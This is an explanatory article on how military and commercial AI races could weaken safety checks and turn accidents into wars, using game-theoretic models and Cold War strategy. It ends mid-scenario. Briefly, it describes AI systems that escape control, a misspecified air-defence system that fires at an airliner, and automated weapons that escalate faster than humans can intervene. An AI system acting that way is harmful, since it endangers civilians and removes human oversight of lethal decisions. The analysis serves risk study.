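# Competition and accidents in military AI: arms races, fog of war and flash wars

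## What is claimed: rivalry, accidents, fog of war and flash wars

Militaries use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets, steer drones and shoot down incoming missiles. For about a decade, writers on defence and on AI safety have argued that rivalry makes these uses more dangerous than they have to be. States and companies that fear falling behind their rivals rush systems into service, and some of those systems fail. A failure might start or widen a war without anyone deciding to, if it happens between armed opponents who distrust each other and whose machines react faster than their officers can think.

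The argument runs in four steps:

1. Rivalry leads to haste: each side tries to develop or field a system before the other does.
2. Haste leads to weaker checks, meaning less testing before a system enters service and less human supervision once it is there.
3. Weaker checks lead to accidents.
4. Accidents lead to escalation, because the other side takes an error for an attack and answers it.

One can accept some of these claims and doubt the rest. Competition may push a company to rush out a faulty product without leading to armed conflict, and a satellite may mistake sunlight for a missile launch even when an arms race played no part in the error.

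### Rivalry and haste

People often call any technological rivalry an arms race. The political scientist Michael Wallace, who published much-criticised statistics on arms races and wars in 1979, used the term more strictly. He defined an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more states, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic factors. Scholars disagree about whether the current competition in AI fits that definition. The looser term "AI race" covers competition between states or companies to develop or deploy AI first, regardless of military spending.

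Either kind of race can start without an aggressor. One state takes steps to protect itself, others feel less safe as a result, and they arm in turn. John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, apply the idea to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. They argue that a race speeds up when a new technology promises a clear military advantage and seems close at hand. Each side watches the other's progress, guesses at what it cannot see, and speeds up to avoid falling behind. Development may then move faster than any negotiation over a ban.

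Their example of this reasoning is a March 2016 statement by Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense. He said the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, and would delegate authority only where events move too fast for humans to react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But he acknowledged that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete.

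Such reasoning can rest on very little information. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote that the main rationale for building fully autonomous weapons "seems to be the assumption that others ...", and warned that this could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Klare (2018), reviewing the book, adds that even exaggerated accounts of Chinese and Russian progress are enough to support the Pentagon's case for doing more.

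In *A Million Mistakes a Second*, a Foreign Policy article from the same year, Scharre also linked haste to weaker checks. He wrote that militaries are unlikely to field weapons they know they cannot control, but that a military that must choose between falling behind and deploying a weapon before testing is complete will probably do what it takes to keep pace. This forecast is plausible, but it needs evidence from the choices commanders have made.

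### Two senses of "amplify"

An accident is unintended harm caused by a malfunction, a wrong output or a wrong use of a system. A near miss is an error that someone caught before it did harm. In *Normal Accidents*, quoted in OODA Loop's *AI Accidents Framework from the Georgetown University CSET* (2021), the sociologist Charles Perrow used "accident" more narrowly, to mean substantial damage that disrupts the system's future output. The wider definition is necessary for military AI because a missile battery that shoots down the wrong aircraft may still work perfectly afterwards.

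The claim that rivalry amplifies accidents can mean that it makes them more frequent or that it makes each one worse. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, includes both in risk, which he defines as the probability of a failure combined with its consequences. The consequences depend on what he calls damage potential, the harm a system could do before a person is able to correct it. Damage potential grows with the hazard of the task (small for a toaster, large for a missile battery), the speed of the system, and the time between the first wrong action and the correction.

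A hypothetical example shows how much the second part matters. Suppose the software is equally likely to misread a radar track in each of three cases. If a battery waits for an operator's approval before every shot, the operator has a chance to notice a fault after one bad engagement. If the battery fires by itself every ten seconds and the operator needs two minutes to see the problem and stop it, there are twelve bad engagements. If fifty such batteries run the same software in the same conditions, there are six hundred.

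Scharre distinguishes three forms of human control. A semi-autonomous system stops and waits for a human "in the loop" to approve its action. A supervised system carries on unless a human "on the loop" intervenes. When a system is fully autonomous, nobody can intervene in time. In many military uses, AI does not control a weapon. Decision-support systems analyse information or propose actions while a person formally decides, which raises the question of how much that person really contributes to the decision.

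Cutting back on tests mostly increases the number of failures, while removing human supervisors mostly increases the harm from each failure. Supervisors also turn some accidents into near misses. A race could therefore make accidents worse even among militaries that test carefully, if it pushed them towards faster weapons with less supervision.

Even without rivalry, careful militaries would have accidents. Following Perrow, Scharre argues that complex systems whose parts interact quickly will eventually fail, and that better design and testing only make failures rarer. War adds causes of failure that a power station does not face, because an opponent hides information, hacks the system, feeds it false data, or learns its habits and exploits them. The claim about rivalry is therefore that competing militaries will have more accidents, or worse ones, than they would if they felt free to take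 their time.

### Three ways an AI system fails

Arnold and Toner (2021) sort failures into three types in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Their scheme draws on work by the AI company DeepMind.

A failure of robustness is a malfunction caused by unusual inputs. Arnold and Toner imagine an American missile-defence system that can fire interceptors by itself when it detects a launch with high certainty. Odd atmospheric conditions produce a glare over the Bering Strait, and the system misidentifies it as a series of missile launches and fires. Chinese early-warning radar picks up the interceptors, and commanders, believing they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike.

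In a failure of specification, the system does what its designers told it to do, but their instructions differ slightly from what they wanted. The brief illustrates this with civilian cases, such as a utility's software that maximises profit during a heat wave and wrecks the turbines because nobody told it to account for wear and tear. For a military example, suppose that engineers train an air-defence system to maximise the share of hostile aircraft it shoots down, with no penalty for mistaken shots. The system will then fire at every doubtful track, including an airliner that has strayed off course.

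A failure of assurance means that people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, although humans were in the loop both times. Scharre blames "unwarranted trust" in the automation. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to believe a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Because of it, an operator can give the approval a rule requires without really checking the machine's output.

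Arnold and Toner's brief lists five risk factors: competitive pressure, complexity, operation too fast for human intervention, untrained or distracted users, and the use of one model in many places at once. They expect companies, militaries and governments under competitive pressure to deploy faulty systems, use them recklessly, or cut corners on testing and operator training. Their precedent is the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing developed under extreme time pressure to compete with an Airbus model. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing hundreds of people. The case illustrates the first three steps well, from rivalry through haste to accident. But it is a single case, chosen because it ended badly, and the aircraft did not use machine learning.

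### Fog of war and flash wars

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general and theorist, wrote in *On War* (1832) that most of what a commander must act on lies in a fog of uncertainty. The term "fog of war" now means uncertainty in a conflict about what is happening, who did it and what the other side intends. The imagined Chinese commanders are wrong about intent. Their radar correctly shows interceptors in the air, but they mistake the interceptors' purpose. The result is unintended escalation, in which a conflict grows through error, malfunction or misreading and not because a leader chose it.

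A flash war is fighting that starts or escalates through the interaction of automated systems faster than people can intervene. The term is modelled on "flash crash", a market collapse and recovery within minutes, driven largely by interacting trading programs. The best-known flash crash happened on May 6, 2010. Scharre did much to spread the term "flash war" in 2018 through his *Foreign Policy* article and his book *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018), which has a part titled "Flash War". He had already drawn the comparison with markets in a 2016 report, where he gave the main reason it offers little comfort, which is that regulators can halt trading on an exchange but war has no arbiter to call a time-out.

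The term is older than 2018. Velez-Green, then a research intern at CNAS, used it in *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015), an essay for the defence news site Defense One. Someone may have used it earlier.

The essay opens with the example of a textbook on fly genetics whose price on Amazon passed $23.6 million in April 2011 because two booksellers had left their pricing to programs. One program set its price at 1.27059 times the other's, and the second set its own at 0.9983 times the first. Each full round multiplied both prices by about 1.268. At that rate, a $100 book would reach $23.6 million in about 52 rounds. Neither program malfunctioned, and each followed a sensible enough rule, but the two rules together produced an absurd price.

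Velez-Green feared the same loop in cyberspace. In this hypothetical scenario, Country A breaks into Country B's networks to steal information. B's automated defences trace the intrusion and attack A's networks, A's defences respond in kind, and the exchange spreads as each side crosses the other's automatic thresholds. Officers who notice in time to stop their own systems might still not do so, because whichever side stops first leaves itself exposed to the other. The scenario assumes that both countries have automated their counterattacks, which Velez-Green noted was not American policy.

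Other writers have used the term more broadly. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, opened an article with an imagined "flash war" between the United States and China in which neither side deploys fully autonomous weapons. Human intervention makes the conflict worse: the leaders of both countries authorise a limited nuclear exchange, and nobody is sure afterwards what caused it. On the stricter definition, this is unintended escalation under the fog of war, and leaving decisions to fire to humans would not by itself prevent it.

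### One argument for states and companies

Most of these writers had armed forces in mind, but Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, apply one argument to both states and companies. The three worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and wrote for a wide audience. They list "AI race" as one of four sources of catastrophic risk, alongside malicious use, organisational failures and AI systems that escape control. They argue that nations and corporations feel they must build and deploy AI quickly to secure their positions. In their account, each serves its own short-term interest and everyone ends up worse off, as in the nuclear arms race.

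Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI speeds up combat until people can no longer follow it, which presses commanders to hand more decisions to AI and speeds up combat further. They cite MonsterMind, a system that, according to a 2014 leak, the US National Security Agency was developing to detect and block cyberattacks by itself, with the suggestion that a later version might strike back. If several states automated retaliation, a false alarm could grow into full-scale war before anyone stepped in. Competitive pressure also pushes companies to automate labour and put profit before safety. Companies can choose between racing, which means developing at full speed, and pacing, which means limiting development to a speed that safety work can match.

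The early steps of the joint argument apply to both companies and defence ministries, since either can hurry, skimp on tests and cause an accident. But commercial competition alone gives no reason to expect the last step, escalation, because a rival company does not respond with military force. The two races do, however, share technology. Altmann and Sauer observed in 2017 that universities and especially commercial firms were doing much of the research on which autonomous weapons depend, and that militaries were adopting the results. A flaw that a company leaves in its technology under commercial pressure could therefore end up in a weapon, or in the software that advises a general.

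### Which evidence bears on which step

One claim is that rivalry leads to haste, and haste to weaker checks. Researchers can use mathematical models to calculate how much safety competitors would give up under stated assumptions, and experiments with race games to test whether people behave that way when the stakes are small. Government strategies and the conduct of AI companies give more direct evidence of real decisions, but governments and companies control what outsiders learn about them.

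Reported incidents and the history of automated weapons provide evidence on whether weaker checks lead to accidents. They show that systems fail, and often how, but an incident report seldom establishes that a test was skipped because of a rival's progress.

Evidence on escalation comes from strategic argument, simulated crises and past false alarms. Financial markets provide narrower evidence, from real cases in which automated systems drove one another to extremes within minutes, though no weapons were involved. Statistics on arms races and wars connect rivalry directly with war but do not measure the haste, the checks and the accidents in between. No single kind of evidence covers all four steps, so the case for the whole chain has to combine findings about different actors, and often about technologies other than AI.

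## Mathematical models of racing and safety

Economists study races with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They specify the competitors, what each can do and what each wants. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no competitor can gain by changing only its own, though the result may be bad for all of them.

Models of AI races describe how rivalry leads to weaker safety checks. Each model assumes, rather than derives, a formula that converts speed or low safety into a probability of disaster. None of the models below covers escalation between armed opponents.

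### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that later papers still start from. The paper was first a technical report of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016. In the model, several teams race to build the first AI, which they expect to transform the world. Each team has a fixed capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

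The model also includes enmity, written e, which measures how much a team dislikes losing to a rival. At e = 0, a team does not care which team builds a safe AI, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. Suppose each values its own safe success at 1, the rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. The leader is ahead by Δ in capability and chooses safety s. The other team, the laggard, has two options:

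- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI is safe with probability s, so this is worth s(1 − e) to the laggard.
- It can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which makes up for its lower capability. It then wins, and its AI is safe with probability of about s − Δ, so this is worth s − Δ.

The laggard undercuts if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible and still win, so it chooses s = min(1, Δ/e). (Strictly, this is the safest stable outcome. When e is below 1, a laggard that expects to lose anyway could pick an even lower safety level at no cost to itself, and the leader would have to follow it down.)

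Suppose the lead is 0.3. With e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With e = 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The laggard could win in the second case, but only by cutting its safety to 0.3. That would give it an expected value of 0.3, the same as it gets from losing (0.6 × 0.5), so it has no reason to make the cut. If e is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

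Safety depends on the lead as much as on the enmity. When two teams have equal capabilities (Δ = 0), any enmity drives safety to zero, as each team cuts its own safety to get ahead of the other.

According to *Racing to the precipice*, more teams and more enmity can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks counts for more than skill in building the AI. Adding teams usually narrows the gap between the top two, which leaves the leader less room to be careful. If capabilities are spread uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. With enmity e = 1, the average chance of disaster is then 67% for two teams and 83% for five. If skill varies more widely, the gaps are larger and leaders can be more careful.

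Armstrong and his colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities. The two-team case suggests a reason. A team that knows exactly how far behind it is also knows how much safety it must give up to win, while a team that has to guess may give up safety and still lose.

EA Forum's *AI race*, an encyclopedia-style entry, notes that the model applies not only to AI but to any technology where the first team to develop it gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and teams can speed up by relaxing precautions. Some weapons may meet only the second condition, since a drone that arrives a year late is still useful.

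### Races that unfold over time

Each team in this model decides once, without being able to respond to the others. Later authors relaxed this in several ways. The computer scientist The Anh Han and his co-authors split the race into many rounds. In each round, a team either takes precautions or skips them to move faster at some risk of disaster. The case for regulation then depends on how long the race lasts and how dangerous it is.

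*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two further variations. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study a race to deploy a risky technology in which waiting allows more learning, so delay has value apart from caution. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study how competitors in international races invest in safety when they do not know each other's capabilities. This is closer to the position of rival defence ministries than a race in which everyone's progress is public.

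Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University wrote two papers on AI races in 2026. In both, two firms can see and respond to each other's moves, at least after a delay. Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

### Firms that stop for good

The earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two competing firms. Each develops its technology at full speed until it chooses to stop, after which it cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, there is a risk of disaster. The hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time if none has happened yet, depends on the more advanced firm's technology. Once both firms have stopped, the risk ends and they continue to earn profits. A disaster permanently ends both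 firms' profits.

When each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, the race ends between two bounds.

The lower bound is where a monopolist, meaning a firm whose rival has achieved nothing, would stop. No equilibrium ends earlier, because under the paper's assumptions a rival's progress never weakens a firm's incentive to advance.

The upper bound comes from the case where the two firms are level and one expects the other to stop advancing. Continuing would raise the first firm's profit by some percentage a year but put all its future profit at risk. The upper bound is the first point at which the hazard is as large as that percentage. At that point, a firm racing alone would stop. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop too, so neither goes further.

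In one of the paper's examples, firms divide a prize according to their relative technology. For one set of values that Fudenberg and Koh use, the lower bound is about 1.9 units of development time and the upper bound is about 3.5. In the equilibrium they compute for these values, both firms continue to the upper bound. Competition thus takes the technology almost twice as far as a monopolist would, but development eventually stops.

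This restraint depends on quick detection. If a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay, the firm that stopped loses ground in the meantime and the danger continues. If the average delay is long enough, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium. In Fudenberg and Koh's simplest case, the limit on the average delay is (λ − α + β)/(rα), where λ is the hazard, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which the rival's progress lowers it, and r the discount rate. With their illustrative values of λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1, the limit is 15 years if those are yearly rates. It is this long because the hazard is so high that disaster is expected after about a year of racing. At a hazard of 0.55, the limit falls to six years.

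With faster detection the race always ends, but each firm would rather the other stopped first. Both therefore keep racing past the upper bound, and the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection delay.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks that the other may be a type that never stops, whatever happens. With the same numbers and an average detection delay of two years, the formulas give the following results:

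- If a firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- Between about 9% and 17%, rational firms may all stop at once or may all race for ever.
- Above about 17%, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival seems likely enough to hold out. Two rational firms may still race for ever, but at a 50% chance of rationality the probability of this is below 5%.

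These thresholds are surprisingly low because racing leads to near-certain disaster, so a firm loses little by stopping alone and gains a great deal if its rival stops too. If the hazard were smaller, firms would need more trust in each other to stop.

Faster detection can also backfire. It makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner, but it also reduces what a firm loses by racing until it sees the other stop. If both firms wait for the other, neither stops. With trust at about 8%, Fudenberg and Koh find that rational firms can agree to stop at once if the average detection delay is longer than about 2.3 years. Between 2.3 years and about seven months, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. Below seven months, a firm benefits from stopping first, and the race can end again.

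Whether transparency improves safety depends on what it reveals. Armstrong and his colleagues consider information about capabilities, which a lagging competitor can use to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Fudenberg and Koh consider information about whether a rival has stopped, which makes it possible to reward restraint. An inspection regime would probably reveal some of both kinds.

### Firms that choose their speed

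Fudenberg and Koh wrote the second paper after AI executives called in September 2026 for slower development. In their model, each firm can choose any speed from zero to the maximum and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, advances at a fixed fraction g of the maximum speed. There is no danger while the leading firm stays at or below the threshold. If it moves above the threshold, both firms face a hazard, which continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

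Consider two firms that start level with each other and with the threshold. They can race together at full speed or pace together at speed g. Let yearly profits fall in value by r = 0.15 through discounting, let progress by both firms at full speed raise each firm's profit by α − β = 0.1 a year, and let g = 0.5. The hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. In multiples of current yearly profit, the two plans are worth:

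- Pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10
- Racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(0.05 + λ)

Pacing is worth more than racing once the hazard rate λ exceeds 0.05, roughly a 5% chance of disaster a year. Racing is worth 14.3 at a hazard rate of 0.02, where both firms prefer it, but only 6.7 at 0.10.

This compares what both firms get if they do the same thing, which is not yet a condition for an equilibrium. For that, one has to ask whether either firm would gain by changing course alone. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs:

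- Below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium of the kind they mainly study, in which speeds depend only on the current positions. Racing is one.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

The lower cutoff here is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, the same as in the simple comparison, because a firm that stops pacing and races forever can secure at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does. The upper cutoff depends on α itself, and is 0.15 if α = 0.3 and β = 0.2.

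So at a hazard of 0.10, both firms would be better off pacing than racing (10 versus 6.7), but they may still end up racing. If a firm expects its rival to race regardless, slowing down gives it at most a short period of safety. For each unit of capability that a leader gives up, it loses 0.3 in the logarithm of its profit and reduces its cumulative hazard by at most 0.10/0.5 = 0.2. A leader gains by slowing down even against such a rival only when the hazard exceeds 0.15.

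(When the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.)

A higher hazard, faster safety research and more patient firms all favour pacing. But if the leader starts far above the threshold, it loses too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it keeps racing even in the equilibrium built around pacing. The model therefore gives a reason to start slowing down early.

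Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose a firm's new capabilities become visible, and start to affect profits and risk, only when it deploys them after a fixed lag. The firm can then secretly speed up and build a lead before its rival reacts. With the numbers above, pacing can survive a lag of up to about 5.8 years at a hazard of 0.10, but only one year at 0.06, just above the lower cutoff. Above the upper cutoff, it can survive any lag. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to outside evaluators.

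Military programmes are more secretive than commercial ones, and a state cannot easily let a rival's inspectors into a weapons laboratory. If the model applies to states, they should find pacing harder than companies do at the same level of risk.

### When a bigger catastrophe does not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about risk. David Tan, a finance researcher, first circulated the argument in December 2025. Two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all human cognitive work. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, if the system is safe, gains a prize V. The probability that it is safe is π. If it is unsafe, both sides suffer a loss D. In the simplest case the loser of the race gets no share of the prize, so the payoffs are:

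- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I/π, however large the catastrophe would be.

Suppose I = 1, π = 0.5 and D = 10. A state prefers leading to following once the prize exceeds 2, but deployment has a positive expected value only once the prize exceeds 12. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". With a prize of 6, for example, the leader expects −3 and the follower expects −5, so each state prefers to lead, although both would get 0 if neither deployed. If D rises to 100, the upper threshold rises from 12 to 102 and the lower one stays at 2. In this version, greater danger does not make states deploy sooner, but more of their deployments have a negative expected value.

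Danger does speed up the race if each side believes its own system is safer. In the same example with D = 10, a state that thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40% chance would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing, because it believes it is preventing a riskier deployment by its rival. This motive grows with the size of the catastrophe.

Of the three assumptions that produce these results, the most important is that waiting does not stop the rival. The follower's payoff assumes that the other side has deployed, so the comparison leaves out the case in which nobody deploys. Tan defends this on the grounds that the race is already under way. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who consider the choice before a race starts and find that mutual restraint can be stable when the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage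 of moving first. He also contrasts it with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war does raise the threshold for attacking.

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, by contrast, a firm can see its rival slow down and do the same, so restraint can reduce the risk. The models differ mainly on whether a rival would respond to restraint, and Tan's algebra cannot settle this because he assumes the answer. In his formula, safety also improves with time, so both sides would gain from waiting together, but he leaves valuing that option to later work.

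The second assumption is that the winner takes everything. If the follower received about 45% of the prize in the example above, the threshold for deployment would rise to 22, the level that maximises the two sides' joint welfare. The third assumption is that a disaster hurts both sides equally. A penalty on only the side that deploys does not cancel out, and Tan calculates that a penalty of 2D would remove the suicide region.

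This last point matters for military AI because many accidents mainly harm the side that hurried. When Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, they harmed the United States and its allies, not Iraq. For accidents of that kind, Tan's formula implies that greater danger should make a military more cautious. The suicide region better describes a catastrophe that would harm everyone, and perhaps an accidental war.

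In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh get a related result when they change one assumption so that the hazard persists after both firms stop. A firm then stops once its proportional gain from continuing is no greater than the yearly increase in the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the current hazard. If the hazard grows by 0.02 a year and the discount rate is 0.05, a firm facing a current hazard of 0.05 stops if its gain is 20% or less. At a current hazard of 0.25, it stops only if its gain is about 7% or less. A firm with a gain of 10% would therefore stop at the lower hazard but continue at the higher one, where Fudenberg and Koh describe such firms as having "nothing left to lose".

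### How much of the hurry comes from the prize?

The models so far describe when racing can happen. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to measure what drives it. Gan considers three AI companies that each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that at full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

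His measure is a hurdle: the reduction in hazard that a company demands before it accepts one more month of delay. For the racing companies the hurdle is 8.3 percentage points of monthly hazard, in three parts:

- 0.25 points come from ordinary discounting, since a company prefers to be paid sooner.
- 0.50 points arise because each company counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. Gan calls this the hazard externality.
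- About 7.5 points come from the contest, since arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning the commercial prize.

A common rule that set one speed for all three in their joint interest would face only the first part. Gan then calculates what happens without the contest or without the hazard externality. (The 37 months in the table follow from his formula for arrival dates.)

| What drives the companies | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
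|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total improvement. If the hazard externality is removed first, removing the contest then cuts the chance from 33% to 6%, which is only 39% of the total. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives every benefit of speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger.

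The result also depends on the assumed danger. When Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, the contest's share is 69% if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second. Its average share is 44%, which is smaller than the hazard externality's.

The figure of 7.5 depends on Gan's assumption that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability. Gan chooses how strongly the prize rewards speed so that the model produces this share, which means the contest accounts for whatever part of it discounting and the hazard externality don't explain. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, or the period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces the assumed share. The calculation does show that if companies faced a danger of 75% and still raced this hard, impatience and indifference to their rivals' losses would not be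 enough to explain it.

Gan, like Armstrong and his colleagues, finds that more rivals mean more danger. In his model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. He assumes here that when all companies move at the same speed, the industry's total hazard is the same however many there are, so the increase comes from stronger incentives to hurry. If each extra company instead adds its own hazard, each may slow down, but the total danger still rises in the cases he calculates. He cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors in which splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms also shifts them towards speed.

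Restraint by one company helps only a little. If one of the three slows to the speed set by the common rule, the others cut the share of their computing power used for capability from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Raising safety work from 5% to 25% of computing power at every company also has a limited effect. It lowers the chance of catastrophe to 54%, partly because the companies respond by racing faster. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

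As an alternative to a common rule, Gan proposes that every company publish its capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each one's research would advance everyone's technology and danger together. Gan concedes that in practice companies publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. The risk of foreign rivals reading the findings would presumably rule the idea out for weapons.

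### From possible to actual

Mathematical models can show how reasonable competitors who know the danger could still cut back on safety. They can also show that greater danger does not necessarily bring more caution and that more openness may not help.

It is unknown whether the mechanism operates in practice, because nobody has measured the hazard of advanced AI, the enmity between two defence ministries, or how quickly safety research keeps up. The numbers above are illustrations or forecasters' judgements. The models also oversimplify states by treating each as a single decision-maker with one payoff.

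Better measurements would not always settle whether competitors will race, either. In the example from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, at a yearly hazard of 10%, the same two firms with the same payoffs may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. Only observing how real competitors behave can show which they do.

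## How speed and uncertainty could turn an accident into a war

Armed forces often have accidents, and nearly all of them end without a fight. To explain how one could start a war, we need to know why an opponent would respond to an error with force and why nobody would stop the exchange that followed. Most of the explanation predates AI and comes from Cold War strategists, who worried about bombers, radar screens and leaders with only a few minutes to decide.

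### The fear of being second

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) compares surprise attack to an encounter with a burglar. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would rather the burglar just left. But either may shoot first in self-defence because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or expects to be shot.

Can such fears feed on each other until two rational players fight a war that neither wants? Schelling had already put this question in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In his main example, peace is worth 1 to each player. A surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and if both attack at once, each gets 0. Each player also has some known chance p of attacking against its own interest, through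 irrationality or by mistake. Ignoring any fear of the other's fear, a player's two options are worth:

- Waiting: (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−0.5)
- Striking: (1 − p) × 0.5 + p × 0

If p is 20%, waiting is worth 0.7 and striking 0.4. If p is 80%, waiting is worth −0.2 and striking 0.1. The two are worth the same when p is 50%. More generally, if a successful surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim, striking is the better choice once p exceeds 1 − h.

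Here, thinking about what the other player thinks does not increase either player's fear. If p is below the limit for both players, each can see that the other has no reason to strike, so both wait. If p is above the limit for either one, both strike at once.

The fears do multiply if being afraid makes a player more likely to shoot by mistake. Schelling shows that a warning system can have this effect even when the people who run it are perfectly calm. A radar operator can take an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. For a given budget, making one error rarer makes the other more common. A state that becomes more afraid of attack will therefore demand less evidence before it retaliates, which raises the chance that it attacks by mistake. Its rival now faces more danger and lowers its own standard of evidence, and so on. (There is a force in the other direction.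 A rival on high alert is harder to surprise, so a mistaken attack on it costs more.)

Both sides would be safer if they agreed to make their alarms less sensitive, but neither could check whether the other had done so. Sensitivity depends on how long the other side will wait to be sure, and in an automated system it may be a software setting that satellites cannot detect.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why some states can nevertheless wait. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could cut Germany off from its trade and colonies. Fear of a rival's forces matters most to a state that would be ruined if it trusted that rival wrongly. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait for the other side to attack before responding, so it doesn't have to act on ambiguous signs.

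In the numerical example, suppose a successful surprise attack is worth 0.9. Striking first is then the better choice if p exceeds 10%. If both sides protect their forces well enough that an attack achieves surprise only half the time, its value falls to 0.45 and the threshold rises to 55%. Fast weapons and software can undo this protection if they let an attacker disable the other side's forces before anyone can react.

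In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Schelling argued that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A force can have many accidents without making war more likely. Bombers kept in the air might crash more often than bombers kept on the ground, but an enemy cannot destroy them on their runways, so their commanders have time to find out what a strange signal means. Automation complicates Schelling's distinction because people may decide how to respond to an accident months before it happens, when they write the rules that the machines will follow.

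### How a flash war would unfold

Suppose that two hostile navies, Blue and Red, patrol the same strait with uncrewed boats. Both navies allow the boats to defend themselves. A flash war between them would go through five stages, and each needs a condition that the navies could in principle remove:

1. Glare on the water causes a Blue boat to classify a Red boat's turn as an attack run. This error is dangerous only because the two sides' machines operate within range of each other.
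2. The Blue boat fires. Blue must have delegated that decision in advance, or its operators must be approving alerts without checking them.
3. Red's system classifies the shot as the start of an attack. Red's sensors must be unable to distinguish a mistaken shot from a deliberate one.
4. Red's boats fire back, and Blue's boats answer. Red must have delegated the decision too, and each response must be roughly as large as the one before it or larger.
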